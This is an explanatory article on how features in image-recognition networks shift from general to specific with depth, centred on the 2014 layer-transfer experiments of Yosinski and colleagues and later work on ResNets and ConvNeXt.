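# From general to specific: how visual features change with depth in neural networks

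## What it means for a feature to be general or specific

An image-recognition network is a program that takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs a label, such as "tabby cat" or "volcano". It processes the picture in a series of steps called layers, and each layer computes new numbers from those produced by the layer below. These computations depend on adjustable numbers called weights, which start out random. Training gradually adjusts the weights, over many passes through a large set of labelled pictures, towards values that produce the right labels. A layer's features are what it responds to in a picture. Because the weights are set by training and not by a programmer, researchers have to find out afterwards what those features are.

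Researchers nearly always find edge detectors and soft patches of colour in a network's first layer, and the categories of the particular task in its last. An edge detector looks general, since a network for almost any visual task could use it, while a volcano detector looks specific. Researchers study where between the first and last layers features change from general to specific, how sharp the change is, and how far the answer depends on the experiment.

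### An eight-layer network

Much of the early evidence comes from networks built like AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used to win the 2012 ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a collection of photographs, and the competition used about 1.3 million of them, labelled in 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, which introduced AlexNet, reports that the network has 60 million parameters and 500,000 units. It has five convolutional layers, followed by two fully connected layers and a classification layer.

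A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the picture. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products, so the sum is large where the picture resembles the pattern in the weights. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels wide, 11 pixels high and three deep (for red, green and blue), which makes 363 weights per filter. Sliding one filter over the whole picture produces a map of where its pattern occurs, called a channel. The second layer's filters then slide over a stack of channels, just as the first layer's filters slide over the three colours. Between layers, the network replaces negative sums with zero, and in some places it also shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

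A unit is an element of a layer that outputs a number. All the units in a channel share a filter and differ only in which part of the input they cover, so researchers usually treat the channel as a single unit. In the fully connected layers, every unit instead uses every number from the layer below. The eighth and last layer has one unit for each class. If $x$ is the output of layer seven, layer eight computes a list of scores $z = Wx + b$, where $W$ contains the layer's weights and $b$ contains a fixed offset for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.

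Later designs keep the general plan. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced residual networks, or ResNets, with up to 152 layers. A ResNet groups its convolutional layers into blocks and adds each block's input to its output, so that a block only has to learn a correction to its input. A vision transformer, from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its layers let every patch draw information from every other patch, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood.

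### The first layer and the last

The regularity in the first layer is strong enough that, as Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, remark, anyone who trains on photographs and gets something else tends to suspect badly chosen settings or a software bug. Two kinds of filter dominate. Colour blobs are soft patches of one colour with little other structure. The others resemble Gabor functions, which are waves that fade out under a bell curve. *GaborNet* (2019), which builds such filters into a network on purpose, uses the real part of

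$$g(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{x'^2 + y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) e^{\,i(\omega x' + \psi)},$$

where $x'$ and $y'$ are the pixel coordinates after a rotation by an angle $\theta$. The angle sets the direction of the stripes, $\omega$ their spacing, $\psi$ their offset and $\sigma$ the width of the bell. With a narrow bell only a stripe or two survives, and the filter responds to an edge.

Yosinski and colleagues note that the same filters appear in networks with quite different objectives: classifying labelled pictures, modelling the statistics of unlabelled ones, and learning sparse codes for them. The pattern also appears in networks newer than AlexNet. *Patches Are All You Need?* (2022) shows the first-layer weights of ConvMixer, a convolutional network that starts by cutting the picture into patches. These weights include Gabor-like filters and "colorful globs", along with some that look like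 noise.

Looking at filters is a weak form of measurement, and Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, replaced it with a number. They took small patches of the training pictures and found the patterns $u_i$ along which the patches vary most, which for photographs run roughly from coarse stripes to fine ones. Then they computed how strongly the $K$ filters $w_k$ of a first layer respond, on average, to each pattern:

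$$e_i^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (w_k^\top u_i)^2.$$

The list of values $e_i$ is the layer's energy profile. For VGG11, a plain convolutional network with 11 layers, profiles from different seeds (random starting points) correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 on three datasets. Profiles from VGG11 and a ResNet correlated at 0.80 to 0.92. Trained filters had almost no correlation with their own random starting values, so the similarity between networks comes from training. Different sets of filters can have the same profile, since suitable mixtures of a layer's filters have the same profile as the originals. Similar profiles therefore show that first layers are sensitive to the same scales of detail, but not that they contain the same filters.

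At the other end of the network, units are specific by construction. A unit that stands for "volcano" is of no use in a network that classifies car models. Yosinski and colleagues inferred from these two ends that features must change from general to specific somewhere in between. The inference seems sound but isn't very informative, because it would also hold if seven layers were fully general and only the eighth were not. They therefore asked whether a layer's generality can be quantified, whether the change happens suddenly at one layer or gradually over several, and whether it happens near the bottom, middle or top of the network.

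In transfer learning, an engineer with few images starts from a network that someone else trained on many. The distinction between general and specific features was of practical interest because the general layers are the ones worth reusing.

### Weights and activity

Once training ends, a layer's weights stay fixed, but its activity, which is its output in response to a picture, changes with the picture. The layer's representation is the table of its activity over a set of pictures, with a row for each picture and a column for each unit. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, also distinguish weights, which they call "encodings", from representations.

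The first-layer weights of two networks can be compared directly, even by eye, because they apply to pixels, which come in the same order in every network. Deeper weights can't be compared this way because they apply to the channels of the layer below. Channel 17 of the first layer may detect vertical edges in one network and green blobs in another, depending on the random seed, so a second-layer weight on that channel can mean different things in the two networks. If two channels are swapped along with the matching weights in the layer above, the network gives exactly the same labels, even though its table of weights looks different. The channels of one network can also be mixtures of the channels of another, in which case reordering them isn't enough to make the networks match.

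Guth and Ménard avoid the problem by first aligning the networks' activity. Write $\phi(x)$ and $\phi'(x)$ for the activity of two networks at the same layer in response to picture $x$. They find the rotation (strictly, the orthogonal matrix) $A$ that minimises the average of $\|A\phi(x) - \phi'(x)\|^2$ over pictures. If the fit is good, a unit with weights $w$ in the next layer of one network responds to pictures in much the same way as a unit with weights $w' \approx Aw$ in the other. The comparison of deep weights is therefore only as good as the match between the activities.

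Because of this dependence, a researcher who wants to test layer five of a network in a transfer experiment has to copy layers one to four into the new network along with it. Otherwise, layer five's weights would apply to the wrong channels.

### Transferable, convergent, class-selective

"General" and "specific" can refer to several properties of a layer that don't always occur together. A layer is transferable if its features work well in a network for another task. It is convergent if independently trained networks learn similar features at that depth. It is class-selective if its units respond mainly to one category.

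Yosinski and colleagues define generality as the extent to which features learned on task A can be used for task B, which they test by freezing copied layers and retraining the rest. Generality in this sense depends on both the layer and the pair of tasks, so the same layer may be general for two sets of animal photographs but specific when the second set shows furniture. They became interested in the subject, though, because different networks kept learning the same filters.

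*Convergent Learning* (2015) named that second property, in which networks with different random initializations learn largely the same features. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) review a good deal of evidence that representations are similar across seeds, widths and architectures, but they note that the extent of the similarity is not fully known and depends heavily on how it is measured.

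In *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018) argue from transferability to convergence. If one representation works well for many tasks, they reason, then networks that learn any of those tasks well will all find it. They therefore call a layer general when networks trained on different tasks learn similar representations at that layer. The argument is plausible, but several representations might work equally well, and training might find a different one each time.

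Magill and colleagues trained small networks on a non-visual task, computing the electric potential around a charge in a square box, and varied the task by moving the charge. In networks 20 units wide, the third and fourth layers each differed from their counterparts in other networks in about 15% of their components, even when the charge was in the same place and only the random seed differed. That difference cannot be specificity to the task, because the task was the same, so they counted as specificity only the further loss of agreement when the charge moved. In this family of tasks, generality measured this way matched the results of transfer experiments on the same networks very well.

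In image networks, it is easier to separate whether networks converge on a feature from whether the task needs it. Chowers and Weiss trained convolutional networks with the first layer frozen at its random starting values, and the deep ones did about as well as usual on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Random filters were thus about as useful there as the filters that trained networks converge on. The same energy profile also emerged, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96, when they trained networks on randomly assigned labels, for which no filter can be especially suitable. They attribute the profile to the statistics of image patches and the way training proceeds. The frozen-layer result may not carry over to harder tasks, since Yosinski and colleagues found that random first-layer filters reduced the accuracy of their ImageNet network. Still, convergence alone is poor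 evidence that a task needs the features.

Random labels also provide the clearest example at the top of the network. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with its true labels and five more on one fixed random shuffle of the labels, which a network can only memorise picture by picture. They compared the similarity of representations within each group, layer by layer. Networks in the two groups agreed equally well in the early layers, but those with true labels agreed more in the later layers. At the softmax output, the networks within each group were nearly identical on the training pictures. The five trained on shuffled labels had all memorised the same arbitrary answers, but their outputs no longer agreed on new pictures.

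Morcos and colleagues did not test these output layers on a second task, but the layers probably wouldn't help with one. They are convergent on the training pictures, and each unit responds to one "class", but the classes correspond to nothing in the pictures. Less extreme output layers have a similar limitation. Yosinski and colleagues left layer eight out of their transfer tests because an output layer trained only on A's classes would not work for B.

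Convergence and class-selectivity can rise together in the layer that feeds the classifier. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training three network designs on seven datasets long after the networks labelled almost every training picture correctly. In that layer, the representations of the training pictures in each class moved towards a single point. The points for the $C$ classes spread out as evenly as geometry allows, with a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$ between any two directions from the centre, which is $-1/9$ for ten classes. Two networks trained on unrelated ten-class tasks would therefore tend towards the same arrangement of points, although the points would represent different pictures. A layer that maps every training picture of a dog breed to the same point has also discarded differences within the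 breed that another task might need.

Features that separate the training classes more sharply can be less useful for other tasks. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compares 50-layer ResNets trained on ImageNet with nine different loss functions, the formulas that score a network's errors during training. Class separation is defined as one minus the ratio of the average distance between pictures of the same class to the average distance between all pictures. With the standard softmax loss, ImageNet accuracy was 77.0% and class separation was 0.349. With squared error, accuracy was almost the same, at 77.2%, but class separation was 0.845. A linear classifier trained on the frozen layer below the output to recognise car models reached 60.3% accuracy with the softmax network and 15.3% with the squared-error network. The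 gap was much smaller on a set of cat and dog breeds, 92.0% against 84.7%, and 25 of those 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes.

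## The 2014 experiment: freezing and transferring layers one at a time

The car-model comparison tests only the layer just below the output. To find the depth at which features stop serving a new task as well as the old one, Yosinski and colleagues cut an eight-layer network at each depth in turn and measured how well the lower part worked on a second task. They also found, unexpectedly, that cutting a trained network in the middle can lower its accuracy even when the task stays the same.

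### Four kinds of network

The researchers divided ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into two sets of 500, A and B, each with about 645,000 training pictures. They trained two networks of the AlexNet design, baseA on A and baseB on B. Then, for each layer n from 1 to 7, they copied layers 1 to n from a base network into a new one, gave the layers above n random starting weights, and trained the new network on B. When n is 3, for example, the new network has three copied layers and five that start from scratch.

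The copied layers can come from baseA or baseB. Their weights can either stay fixed (frozen) or keep changing as the rest of the network trains (fine-tuned). These two choices give four kinds of network for each n.

| Network | Source of copied layers | Copied layers | What a comparison with baseB measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BnB | baseB | frozen | the cost of cutting and retraining, with no change of task |
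| BnB+ | baseB | fine-tuned | the effect of restarting the upper layers and training for longer |
| AnB | baseA | frozen | the cost of cutting plus the cost of changing task |
| AnB+ | baseA | fine-tuned | whether earlier training on A still matters after every layer has trained on B |

Yosinski and colleagues call BnB a selffer network, because its lower layers come from a network trained on its own task. It serves as the control for AnB. They also trained the reverse networks, such as BnA, and pooled the results from both directions, because they had assigned categories to the two sets at random. Four random splits gave them eight base networks. Training each network took 450,000 steps, or about nine and a half days on one graphics processor.

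A random split makes A and B similar tasks. ImageNet includes 13 members of the cat family, from the tabby to the cheetah, so each half contains six or seven of them on average. It also includes 118 kinds of dog. Training on A therefore tends to produce features, even in the upper layers, that also help classify the cats and dogs in B.

### Results when the tasks are similar

The base networks labelled 62.5% of new pictures correctly. The same design reached 57.5% on all 1,000 categories, where it had twice as many categories to choose from. The four kinds of network differ fairly little in accuracy, with all results between 52% and 66%.

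In the selffer networks, freezing one or two layers did not lower accuracy. Freezing three to six layers did, most at four and five, even though the remaining layers were retrained on the same task the frozen layers had been trained on. Accuracy was nearly back to the base level with six layers frozen and stayed there with seven.

This dip occurred even though the frozen layers held the necessary information. Before the cut, baseB reached 62.5% with upper weights built on these same layers, but retraining failed to find an equally good set. Yosinski and colleagues attribute the failure to fragile co-adaptation, in which neighbouring layers adjust to each other during joint training in a way that the upper layers can't recover alone. Suppose a channel in layer four responds to both wheels and eyes, and layer five distinguishes them by combining this channel with several others in exact proportions.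 If layer five restarts from random weights while layer four can't change, training may settle on a cruder combination.

The dip presumably disappears near the bottom because six or seven layers can still adjust to one another. Near the top there is little to relearn. At n = 7 only the classification layer restarts, and training a single softmax layer on fixed inputs can't get stuck in a poor local solution. The fine-tuned selffer networks, BnB+, performed about as well as baseB at every depth. Restarting the upper layers therefore did no harm when every layer could learn, which suggests that freezing the lower layers causes the dip.

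In the AnB networks, layers one and two transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy fell slightly at n = 3 and more from n = 4 onwards, and was about 8 percentage points below the base level at n = 7. Part of this drop also appears in the selffer networks, where the task never changed, so it can't be attributed entirely to a steady change from general to specific features beginning around layer three.

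### Subtracting the control

The selffer accuracy splits the total drop at each depth into two parts:

$$\text{baseB} - \text{A}n\text{B} = (\text{baseB} - \text{B}n\text{B}) + (\text{B}n\text{B} - \text{A}n\text{B}).$$

Yosinski and colleagues attribute the first bracket to lost co-adaptation and the second to specificity. In the example calculation below, the base accuracy and the 8-point drop at layer seven come from their paper, and the other figures are invented to fit the pattern it describes.

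| Illustrative accuracy (%) | Cut after layer 4 | Cut after layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| baseB | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| BnB | 59.5 | 62.0 |
| AnB | 58.5 | 54.5 |
| Total drop | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Lost co-adaptation | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Specificity | 1.0 | 7.5 |

The control shows that most of the drop in performance at layer four comes from cutting the network there. Without it, a reader would conclude that layer four's features are about half as specific as layer seven's. In the real data, Yosinski and colleagues found that lost co-adaptation accounted for most of the drop at layers three, four and five, while specificity accounted for most of it at layers six and seven.

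The two bracketed terms always add up to the total, but calling the second one specificity assumes that the cut does as much damage when the task changes as when it doesn't, which may be false. In a selffer network, a good set of upper weights is known to exist, and training only has to find it again. Nobody knows how good the best possible upper weights are for layers copied from A, or whether they are harder to find. If they are harder to find, the second term includes some training difficulty as well as specificity.

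The selffer drop also occurs in other networks. Sato, Ishikawa and colleagues (2019), in *Breaking Inter-Layer Co-Adaptation by Classifier Anonymization*, trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. They froze everything below the last three layers, which corresponds to n = 5 in AlexNet, and retrained those three on the same pictures. Test error rose under all four ordinary training methods they tried. One of these was dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Its inventors recommended it as a way to reduce co-adaptation.

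They attribute this to joint training, which lets features become needlessly complicated. The upper layers learn to separate the features however tangled they are, and the lower layers then adjust to suit those particular upper layers. To prevent this, they trained the lower layers against a series of weak classifiers, each fitted briefly to a small batch of pictures and then discarded. A new classifier trained on the resulting features with ten CIFAR-10 pictures, one per category, had an average error of 14.45%. With ordinary features, a new classifier needed 10,000 pictures to reach 14.50%.

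So fragile co-adaptation seems to depend on how a network is trained, and the dip in the middle of AlexNet is probably not a fixed property of middle layers. Features without co-adaptation might not transfer better, though. Sato and colleagues tested such features on the original categories, and the features of each category clustered tightly. In Kornblith and colleagues' comparison of loss functions, tighter clustering was associated with worse transfer.

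### The benefit that survives fine-tuning

Yosinski and colleagues report that the AnB+ networks did better than baseB, the networks trained on B from the start, by an average of 1.6% across all seven depths and 2.1% when they kept at least five layers. This surprised them because people usually transfer features to avoid overfitting on a small dataset, and B is large. The AnB+ networks had also trained for another 450,000 steps on B, with every layer free to change.

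Longer training doesn't explain most of the gain, because the BnB+ networks trained for just as long and AnB+ still beat them by 1.4% on average, or by 1.7% when at least five layers were kept. But BnB+ doesn't control for the number of different pictures. AnB+ networks trained on both halves of ImageNet, while BnB+ networks trained on the same half twice, so some of the gain may come from the extra photographs, whatever their labels.

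The gain is also weak evidence about the generality of any particular layer. It was nearly as large with one copied layer as with seven, so it doesn't show the change with depth seen in the frozen networks. Earlier training can help even when the tasks have no obviously shared features. Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, found that training a small network on pictures of random coloured pixels made it faster at memorising random labels for CIFAR-10 photographs. They measured training speed, not accuracy on new pictures, so their result doesn't explain the gain in AnB+, but it is a reason not to assume that the gain came from reusable features.

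### Man-made and natural objects

To test transfer between less similar tasks, Yosinski and colleagues put man-made things in A and natural things in B. They split the categories using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy of kinds. Of the 1,000 categories, 522 fall under "artifact" and 410 under "organism". They sorted the remaining 68 by hand, putting pizzas and bagels with the man-made things and strawberries and volcanoes with the natural ones. This gave 551 man-made and 449 natural categories.

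One of the paper's reviewers called the work "a bit empirical" because it depended on manual choices such as this split. Yosinski and colleagues pointed out that these were the only two large groups in the hierarchy that exclude each other, so they had to use their own judgement only for the 68. That seems a fair answer about the choice of categories, but it doesn't show that distance in WordNet is the same as distance between pictures.

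Accuracy fell faster with depth than it had for random halves. At n = 7 the drop was about 25 percentage points, against 8 for random halves. The paper reports no selffer networks for this split, so the drop at the middle layers can't be divided between lost co-adaptation and specificity. This matters less at n = 7, where the selffer networks for random halves had nearly recovered, so most of the 25 points is probably due to specificity.

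Dogs may account for some of the difference between the two splits. All 118 breeds are in the natural half and make up about a quarter of its categories, so training on the man-made half never required a network to distinguish one kind of fur from another. A random split puts about 59 breeds in each half.

Other studies from the period also found that the distance between tasks matters. *Factors of Transferability for a Generic ConvNet Representation* (2014) orders 17 recognition tasks by distance from the source task and reports that distance correlates with performance. In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) fine-tuned AlexNet to find objects from 20 categories in the PASCAL photographs. After training on all of ImageNet, the network reached a mean average precision of 58.3. When they removed every ImageNet category that matched a PASCAL one,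 leaving 771, it scored 57.8. Training on Places, a collection of scenes, gave 53.8, and they quote 41.3 for a network with no earlier training. The exact categories hardly mattered as long as the source was a broad set of pictures of objects.

Huh and colleagues also compared a random split of ImageNet with one much like the man-made/natural split, with 522 categories on one side and 478 on the other. They trained one network on a single side and another on both sides, then retrained the last layer of the second network for the single side. The extra categories helped when the split was random but hurt when the two sides were dissimilar. When they retrained all the layers for a long time, extra pictures of living things improved accuracy on the mostly inanimate side, but extra inanimate pictures didn't help with living things. They suggest this is because people often appear in pictures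 of clothes and buildings, while the reverse is less common. If that is right, a single distance between two tasks is too simple a measure, since transfer can work better in one direction than in the other.

Both halves of the man-made/natural split are colour photographs of the everyday world, with the same kinds of edge, shading and background, so the near-perfect transfer of layers one and two shows only that they are general across photographs of that sort. Huang, Pan and Lei (2019), in *What, Where and How to Transfer in SAR Target Recognition*, ran a harder test by applying the layer-by-layer method to ships in synthetic aperture radar images, and concluded that the findings from natural images don't fully carry over. They report that earlier researchers disagreed about whether features learned from ordinary photographs help with radar at all, and that one group suspected the two kinds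 of image were too different for even the low layers to transfer.

Huang and colleagues also use a different standard, calling a layer general if the network with frozen, copied layers does better than one trained on the target task alone. Training from scratch works badly on a task with few labelled pictures, so a layer can meet this standard without being especially well suited to the task. Yosinski and colleagues gave baseB as many pictures as baseA, so their comparison is less prone to this problem.

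### Random filters as a baseline

A copied layer might work well on a new task only because almost any filters would do. Jarrett and colleagues had reported in 2009 that small networks with random filters could do nearly as well as trained ones on Caltech-101, a dataset of about a hundred categories. So Yosinski and colleagues tested this possibility by training networks whose first n layers kept their random starting weights.

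Accuracy fell quickly with one and two random layers, and was close to chance with three or more. Even features from the distant task did far better. With two random layers, the six trainable layers above evidently couldn't make up for the random filters. It is therefore less likely that transfer at n = 2 was perfect only because those six layers could make up for anything below them. This supports the claim that the first two layers are general.

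The near-chance results with three or more random layers are harder to interpret. Yosinski and colleagues note that training never converged for the network with three random layers, and that other settings might have worked much better. The same design also failed without any random layers in a separate experiment, which reduced the number of pictures per category and used a training schedule less than half as long. Accuracy on all 1,000 categories was 38.4% with 250 pictures per category, but with 100 it fell to 0.11%, about the same as guessing. Nothing was frozen in these networks, and 100 pictures per category surely contain enough information to beat guessing, so chance-level accuracy in this set-up can mean that training broke down.

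Random layers performed much better in later work. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports CIFAR-10 results for networks in which random convolutional layers feed a trained classifier. These networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activity to a standard range and then applies a learned scale and shift.

| Convolutional layers | Random filters | Learned filters |
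|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 68.1% |
| 2 | 74.6% | 83.3% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 89.3% |

Leaving the filters random still lowers accuracy more with depth, from under 2 points to more than 14, but accuracy doesn't collapse. CIFAR-10 is a much easier task than ImageNet, so these figures don't contradict the 2014 result. They do suggest that the steep drop in 2014 was partly due to that experiment's settings.

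### What the remaining layers can make up for

How much random filters reduce accuracy depends heavily on which other parts of the network are trained. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, froze all the ordinary weights of a 200-layer ResNet at random values. When they trained only the output layer on ImageNet, the right label was among the network's top five predictions 2.7% of the time. When they also trained the scale and shift of each channel, which make up a fraction of a percent of the network's parameters, this rose to as much as 57%.

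Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, give a simple reason why some designs cope with random filters so well. They froze the filters that cover more than one pixel and trained everything else, including pointwise weights, which mix the channels at each position without looking at neighbouring positions. If frozen filters $w_1, \dots, w_m$ slide over a channel $x$, and pointwise weights $a_1, \dots, a_m$ mix the results, then

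$$\sum_{j} a_j\,(w_j * x) = \Big(\sum_{j} a_j w_j\Big) * x,$$

where $*$ stands for sliding a filter over the channel. Mixing the outputs of random filters is the same as using one new filter, made by mixing the random ones. A filter three pixels wide and three high has only nine weights per channel, so nine random filters are almost always enough to build any such filter. Real networks often put other operations between the two steps, so the equivalence is only approximate.

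The ImageNet results fit this account. When Gavrikov and Keuper froze the larger filters at random values, networks with pointwise weights after those filters lost between 3.21 and 8.19 percentage points of accuracy. ResNet-18, which isn't arranged this way, lost 35.34. On CIFAR-10, a small ResNet with enough added mixing did slightly better with frozen random filters (91.89%) than the ordinary version did with learned ones (91.60%). These differences are better explained by how well each design's trainable parts can recombine what the filters provide than by whether random filters are general or specific.

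The same caution applies to features copied from another task. A drop in accuracy shows that the layers above the cut couldn't make up for the mismatch, and in the 2014 experiment there are fewer of those layers as n grows. Five layers can rework the copied features at n = 3, but only the classification layer remains at n = 7, and it has to separate the categories with weighted sums of layer seven's activity. Layer seven may contain information about B in a form that a weighted sum can't use.

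Retraining the layers above the frozen ones probably makes the change from general to specific look later than it is. If the features of layer four were already somewhat specific to A, the four trainable layers above them might make up for most of the loss in accuracy, whereas the same mismatch at layer seven would show up almost in full. The finding that specificity dominates only at layers six and seven therefore depends on both the features and the layers left to use them. The experiment also does not test whether baseA and baseB converge on similar features, since it never compares their features directly.

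### Few runs and one design

Each network took more than nine days to train, so Yosinski and colleagues had only a few results per layer. They therefore averaged the gains from fine-tuning over several layers, and argued that repeated runs would probably agree because the results for layers five, six and seven were so close. That argument is reasonable for the fine-tuned networks, whose accuracy barely changes with depth. It is weaker for the frozen networks, whose accuracy changes from layer to layer, so neighbouring layers can't substitute for repeated runs. The broad pattern of almost no loss at the bottom layers and a large loss at the top doesn't depend on small differences, but the exact depth at which specificity overtakes lost co-adaptation does, because it comes from subtracting accuracies only a few points apart.

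The man-made/natural comparison is based on less evidence, because it uses only one split, with one base network for each half. The gap between 25 and 8 points is probably too large to be due to chance, but making the tasks dissimilar in another way could easily have given a different figure.

All these results also come from one architecture, AlexNet. Specificity becomes the larger part of the drop at layer six, which is also the first fully connected layer, so we can't tell from AlexNet alone whether depth or layer type is responsible. Later researchers have repeated the experiment on networks that are convolutional almost to the top.

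## Repeating the transfer experiment on newer convolutional networks

Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) dispute the view that filters become more specific with depth. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, they ran the man-made/natural test on networks that are convolutional all the way up to the classifier. In ResNets they froze whole layers, as Yosinski and colleagues had done in 2014. In ConvNeXt, a newer design, they froze only the weights that detect spatial patterns and retrained the rest, so only the ResNet experiment repeats the 2014 test.

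### Whole layers in ResNets

Babaiee and colleagues transferred the layers of a 50-layer ResNet from the man-made categories to the natural ones. With all 49 convolutional layers frozen, the new network kept 92.5% of its original accuracy. It therefore lost at most 7.5 percentage points, whereas AlexNet lost about 25 at layer seven.

This result bears directly on the 2014 claim, because freezing whole layers preserves what each unit responds to in the picture. It shows that the top of a network can be much less specific than the AlexNet results suggested, although some accuracy is still lost. Babaiee and colleagues show no selffer networks for ResNet-50, so this loss can't be divided as it was for AlexNet. But at this depth only the classification layer starts from random weights, and in AlexNet that barely reduced accuracy when the task stayed the same. Most of the remaining loss is therefore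 probably due to specificity. The loss may even understate the effect of specificity, because Babaiee and colleagues don't mention whether the scales and shifts of batch normalisation stayed trainable, and Frankle and colleagues found that training those alone can make a random ResNet fairly accurate.

ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers kept much more of their accuracy than those with 18 and 34, which came close to AlexNet's level. The small ResNets have no fully connected layers below the classifier, so layer type can't fully explain AlexNet's loss. They do have residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, so Babaiee and colleagues conclude that these connections aren't the main reason ResNet-50 transfers well.

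They also argue that if specialisation were an inherent property of convolutional networks, deeper and more accurate networks should have more of it, and they found the opposite. This counts against any simple rule that features become more specific with each added layer. But the 34-layer and 50-layer designs differ in more than depth. The smaller ResNets pass 512 numbers per picture to the classifier, and the larger ones pass 2,048. A weighted sum of 2,048 features may separate natural categories that a weighted sum of 512 can't, even if each feature is just as closely tied to man-made things. The larger designs also arrange the layers within each block differently. Testing a 34-layer ResNet with a wider top would help separate these explanations.

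### Freezing the late layers instead

Babaiee and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse on ResNet-18, freezing layers from the top down and training the layers below them on the natural categories. They argue that, by the 2014 study's reasoning, the results would mean that late layers are general and early layers specific, the opposite of the usual conclusion.

This criticism is partly fair, since freezing more layers leaves fewer to adapt in either direction. But the reversed experiment has a further problem, because the trainable layers lie below the frozen ones and can change their input. Suppose a frozen upper channel responded to chairs because it combined lower channels for legs and a seat. New lower layers could send it activity for ears and whiskers along the same connections, which would change its feature from chairs to cats without changing its weights.

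The reversed experiment therefore tests whether a new network can use the upper layers' weights, not whether their features are general. In the original version, everything below the cut is copied too, so the features stay the same.

### Separating spatial patterns from channel mixing

The ConvNeXt experiment depends on a kind of layer that AlexNet didn't have. In an ordinary convolutional layer, output channel $m$ is

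$$Z_m = \sum_{c=1}^{C} K_{m,c} * X_c,$$

where $X_c$ is input channel $c$ and $K_{m,c}$ is a small filter. Every pair of input and output channels has its own filter, so the layer detects spatial patterns and mixes channels in one operation.

A depthwise-separable convolution does this in two steps. In the depthwise step, the network slides one filter over each input channel and keeps the results apart:

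$$Y_c = K_c * X_c.$$

In the pointwise step, it adds up those results with a different set of weights for each output channel, treating every position in the picture separately:

$$Z_m = \sum_{c=1}^{C} W_{m,c}\,Y_c.$$

The depthwise filter $K_c$ combines neighbouring positions within a single channel. The pointwise weights $W_{m,c}$ combine channels at a single position.

The split greatly reduces the number of weights. With 384 input channels, 384 output channels and 7×7 filters, an ordinary layer needs about 7.2 million weights, while a depthwise-separable one needs about 166,000, most of them pointwise. *MobileNets* (2017), which used such layers to build networks small enough for mobile devices, reports that the pointwise layers account for 95% of the computation and 75% of the parameters.

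In 2022, Zhuang Liu and colleagues introduced ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows some design choices from vision transformers. *Slimmable ConvNeXt* (2026) describes its basic block. A 7×7-pixel depthwise filter slides over each channel, and the network rescales the results. One set of pointwise weights then expands them to four times as many channels. After a nonlinear step, a second set brings the number back down, and the network adds the block's input to its output.

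ConvNeXt-Tiny has 18 blocks with 96 to 768 channels each. The blocks contain 6,624 depthwise filters of 49 weights each, or about 325,000 weights in total. They also contain nearly 26 million pointwise weights, so the depthwise filters make up about 1.2% of the two combined.

### Freezing only the depthwise filters

Babaiee and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-Tiny on the man-made categories and copied the depthwise filters of the first n blocks into a new network. They froze those filters and trained everything else, including the pointwise weights in the same blocks, from random starting weights on the natural categories. Even with filters copied in all 18 blocks, training could still adjust almost 99% of the blocks' weights, as well as the ordinary convolutions that take in the pixels and those that shrink the maps between groups of blocks.

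| Depthwise filters in the new network | Accuracy on natural categories |
|---|---|
| Learned on the natural categories | 86.9% |
| Copied from the man-made network in all blocks | 86.9% |
| Copied, then shuffled at random across blocks | 86.2% |
| Copied from the first three blocks only and repeated throughout | 86.9% |

Accuracy didn't fall as n increased. The filters of the first three blocks also worked throughout the network, although they had never been trained for the deeper positions. Shuffling reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points. These results are good evidence that the spatial patterns in ConvNeXt's depthwise filters are not specific to a task or a depth.

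### A general filter is not a general feature

The feature that a depthwise filter detects depends on both the filter and the channel it slides over. For example, suppose a filter subtracts the value on the left of each position from the value on the right. On a channel that records brightness, it detects vertical edges. On a channel that responds to fur, it marks the left and right borders of a furry region, and on a channel that responds to wheels, it marks the sides of a wheel.

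That channel is a product of the mixing weights below. Leaving out the nonlinear steps, the shortcuts and the expansion in the middle of each block, the output of a depthwise filter in block $\ell$ is

$$Y_c^{(\ell)} = K_c^{(\ell)} * \sum_{j} W_{c,j}^{(\ell-1)}\,Y_j^{(\ell-1)}.$$

In the ConvNeXt experiment, the new network took its depthwise filters $K$ from the network trained on man-made things, but it learned every $W$ from pictures of natural things. It could therefore build features for natural things at every depth. Two networks with identical depthwise filters throughout could still have no deep features in common.

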